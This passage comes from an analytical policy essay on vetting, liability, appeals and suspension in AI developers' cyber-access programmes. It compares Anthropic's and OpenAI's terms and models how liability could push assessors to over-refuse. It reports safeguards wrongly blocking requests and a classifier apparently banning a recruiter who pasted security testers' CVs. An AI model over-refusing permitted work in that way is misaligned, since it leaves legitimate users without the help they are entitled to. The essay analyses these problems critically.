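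| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What customers must report | A compromised account | Any suspected unauthorised access or use outside the approved purpose |
| Who covers claims by victims when a customer breaks the rules | The customer, with no cap | The customer, with no cap |
| Compensation for suspended access | None | No refund |
| Reasons for refusing an application | No promise published | Support cannot describe the checks behind a failed verification |
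| Appeal against a refusal | None published | None published |
| Reports of misuse to vetting bodies | None published | None published |

If the payroll victim sued Anthropic, the terms would normally require Dunmore Lane to defend the claim and pay any damages. The exceptions cover Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement and violations of law, but don't mention negligence. Anthropic might therefore try to make Dunmore Lane pay even if Anthropic had carelessly ignored its own monitoring. The arrangement protects Anthropic only as long as Dunmore Lane can pay. The victim never agreed to these terms, so they would not limit what it could claim from Anthropic.

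Anthropic supplies its services "as is", and for most disputes with customers it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A contractor that had paid $3,000 in that time could recover no more than that, and would have to use arbitration if informal talks failed. The terms exclude all liability for the consequences if Anthropic suspends the contractor during an attack. A refused applicant could claim even less, because neither company promises anyone access.

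OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The checks can also wrongly exclude honest users. After finding a technical fault in its identity verification, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users. It accepted that the error was its own, explained it at least briefly and apologised, but the users had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval.

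OpenAI sometimes lets applicants retry a failed identity check, but its support staff cannot override the result. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an applicant says they passed the identity check but were still refused. Support staff reportedly could not find out why or escalate the case. This one person's account is unverified but consistent with OpenAI's published policy.

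Anthropic has a form for approved users who think its safeguards have wrongly blocked a request, and promises that its team will look at the specific block (Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026)). Its guidance offers nothing similar to rejected applicants, who can only reapply.

Both companies hear appeals against account bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and 42,000 overturned bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. These figures cover every kind of ban, and Anthropic was reviewing its own decisions, but they suggest that appeals uncover many mistakes. An appeal is less useful when the company doesn't explain its decision. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter claims that OpenAI banned him after he pasted in security testers' CVs, then rejected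 his appeal with a standard message. He suspected that nobody had read the appeal.

### Assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong

Thompson returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), which deals with how complex organisations can assign responsibility in advance. An access programme could begin by giving each decision a named owner who records the reasons for it. One person at the accrediting body would own the decision to vouch for Dunmore Lane, and one at the developer would own the decision to grant access. The owners' names could stay confidential so attackers couldn't target them, but an investigator would know whom to ask. An owner would not automatically be at fault for a wrong decision, since a careful person can still approve someone who later turns out to be dishonest.

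The vetting body and the developer should also tell each other about misuse. If a developer suspends a firm, it could tell the vetting body within a day what type of misuse it suspects and whether the misuse is confirmed. The vetting body could reply with any open complaints. In Dunmore Lane's case, somebody would then have seen the complaint and the flagged requests together. The firm should be able to respond before anyone treats a suspicion as confirmed.

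Anthropic's confidentiality terms would normally prevent it from sharing a customer's prompts and the model's answers with an accrediting body. The terms treat both as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic can share only with its own staff, agents and advisers, or when the law requires it. Applicants could consent to limited misuse reports when they apply. Anthropic has already relaxed confidentiality for Glasswing partners so that they could share their findings, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

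Either the developer or the vetting body should be able to suspend access, but the vetting body's suspension could expire after three days unless the developer confirmed it. The developer would then have time to check its records, and an unproven complaint would not shut a firm out for months. Where possible, a suspension should cover only one user, because cutting off a whole firm could leave its other clients without help.

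Shared liability would work best if each party paid for its own failures, the assessor for skipping an agreed check and the developer for ignoring an alert. Judging by Cheng's model, splitting every loss equally would weaken both parties' reasons to be careful. Victims should be able to claim the full amount from either party at fault and leave the two to settle their shares. Otherwise, victims would have to prove exactly who did what, using records that only the assessor and the developer hold.

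A fast review of refusals would be the most useful change for the hospital. Even a successful application to Anthropic could take all nine days of the outage, because the contractor would need one approval for Defense Access and then another to work for a client.

An emergency reviewer who had not made the original decision could call the hospital, confirm the contract and approve one named person for three days. The developer could limit that person to the hospital's systems and watch the work closely. A criminal might pretend to be a hospital contractor, so the reviewer should look up the hospital's number independently.

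The hospital could also look for another firm that already has access. Under OpenAI's partner programme, security companies can use its cyber models on a customer's behalf and deliver the results. This would help if a partner were free that day, but its staff would have to learn an unfamiliar network during an attack.

### Whether liability would cause more refusals

The main objection to making vetting bodies liable is that they would refuse anyone who looked slightly risky. Suppose an assessor gains $5,000 in future business from passing an applicant and would have to pay $10 million if the applicant misused the model. The assessor would pass only applicants with less than a 1-in-2,000 chance of misuse. If each legitimate user's access is worth $100,000 to the public and each misuse costs $10 million, the public would gain from admitting anyone with a risk below about 1 in 100. The assessor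 would therefore refuse applicants with risks between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100, even though the public would gain from admitting them. The hospital's contractor, with its short history, could easily be one of them.

Judges have long had this worry. *Liability of a Testing Company to Third Parties*, a law review note, quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning that accountants could face enormous claims over "a thoughtless slip or blunder". In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court thought that auditors facing wider liability might stop serving young industries where many companies fail. Neither court measured the effect, but the prediction is plausible for small security firms too.

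A cap on liability would reduce the problem. With a limit of $500,000, the assessor in the example would accept applicants with a risk of up to 1 in 100, the threshold that serves the public best. But victims could be left with up to $9.5 million in uncompensated losses, so the programme would need an insurance fund or a developer willing to cover the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the assessor pays whenever somebody misuses access. Under section 552, the assessor pays only if it was careless, so one that carries out every agreed check and keeps the evidence has much less reason to refuse a qualified newcomer. Assessors might still be nervous, because a court may later decide that they should have made another check, as the Aix ruling shows. A published list of required checks would reduce that uncertainty, but assessors should still have to follow up obvious warning signs.

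The programme would also have to give assessors a reason to avoid wrong refusals, for example by making them refund the application fee and pay for the review whenever a reviewer overturns a refusal. It could also publish each assessor's rate of overturned refusals, so applicants could avoid assessors that refuse too many legitimate defenders.
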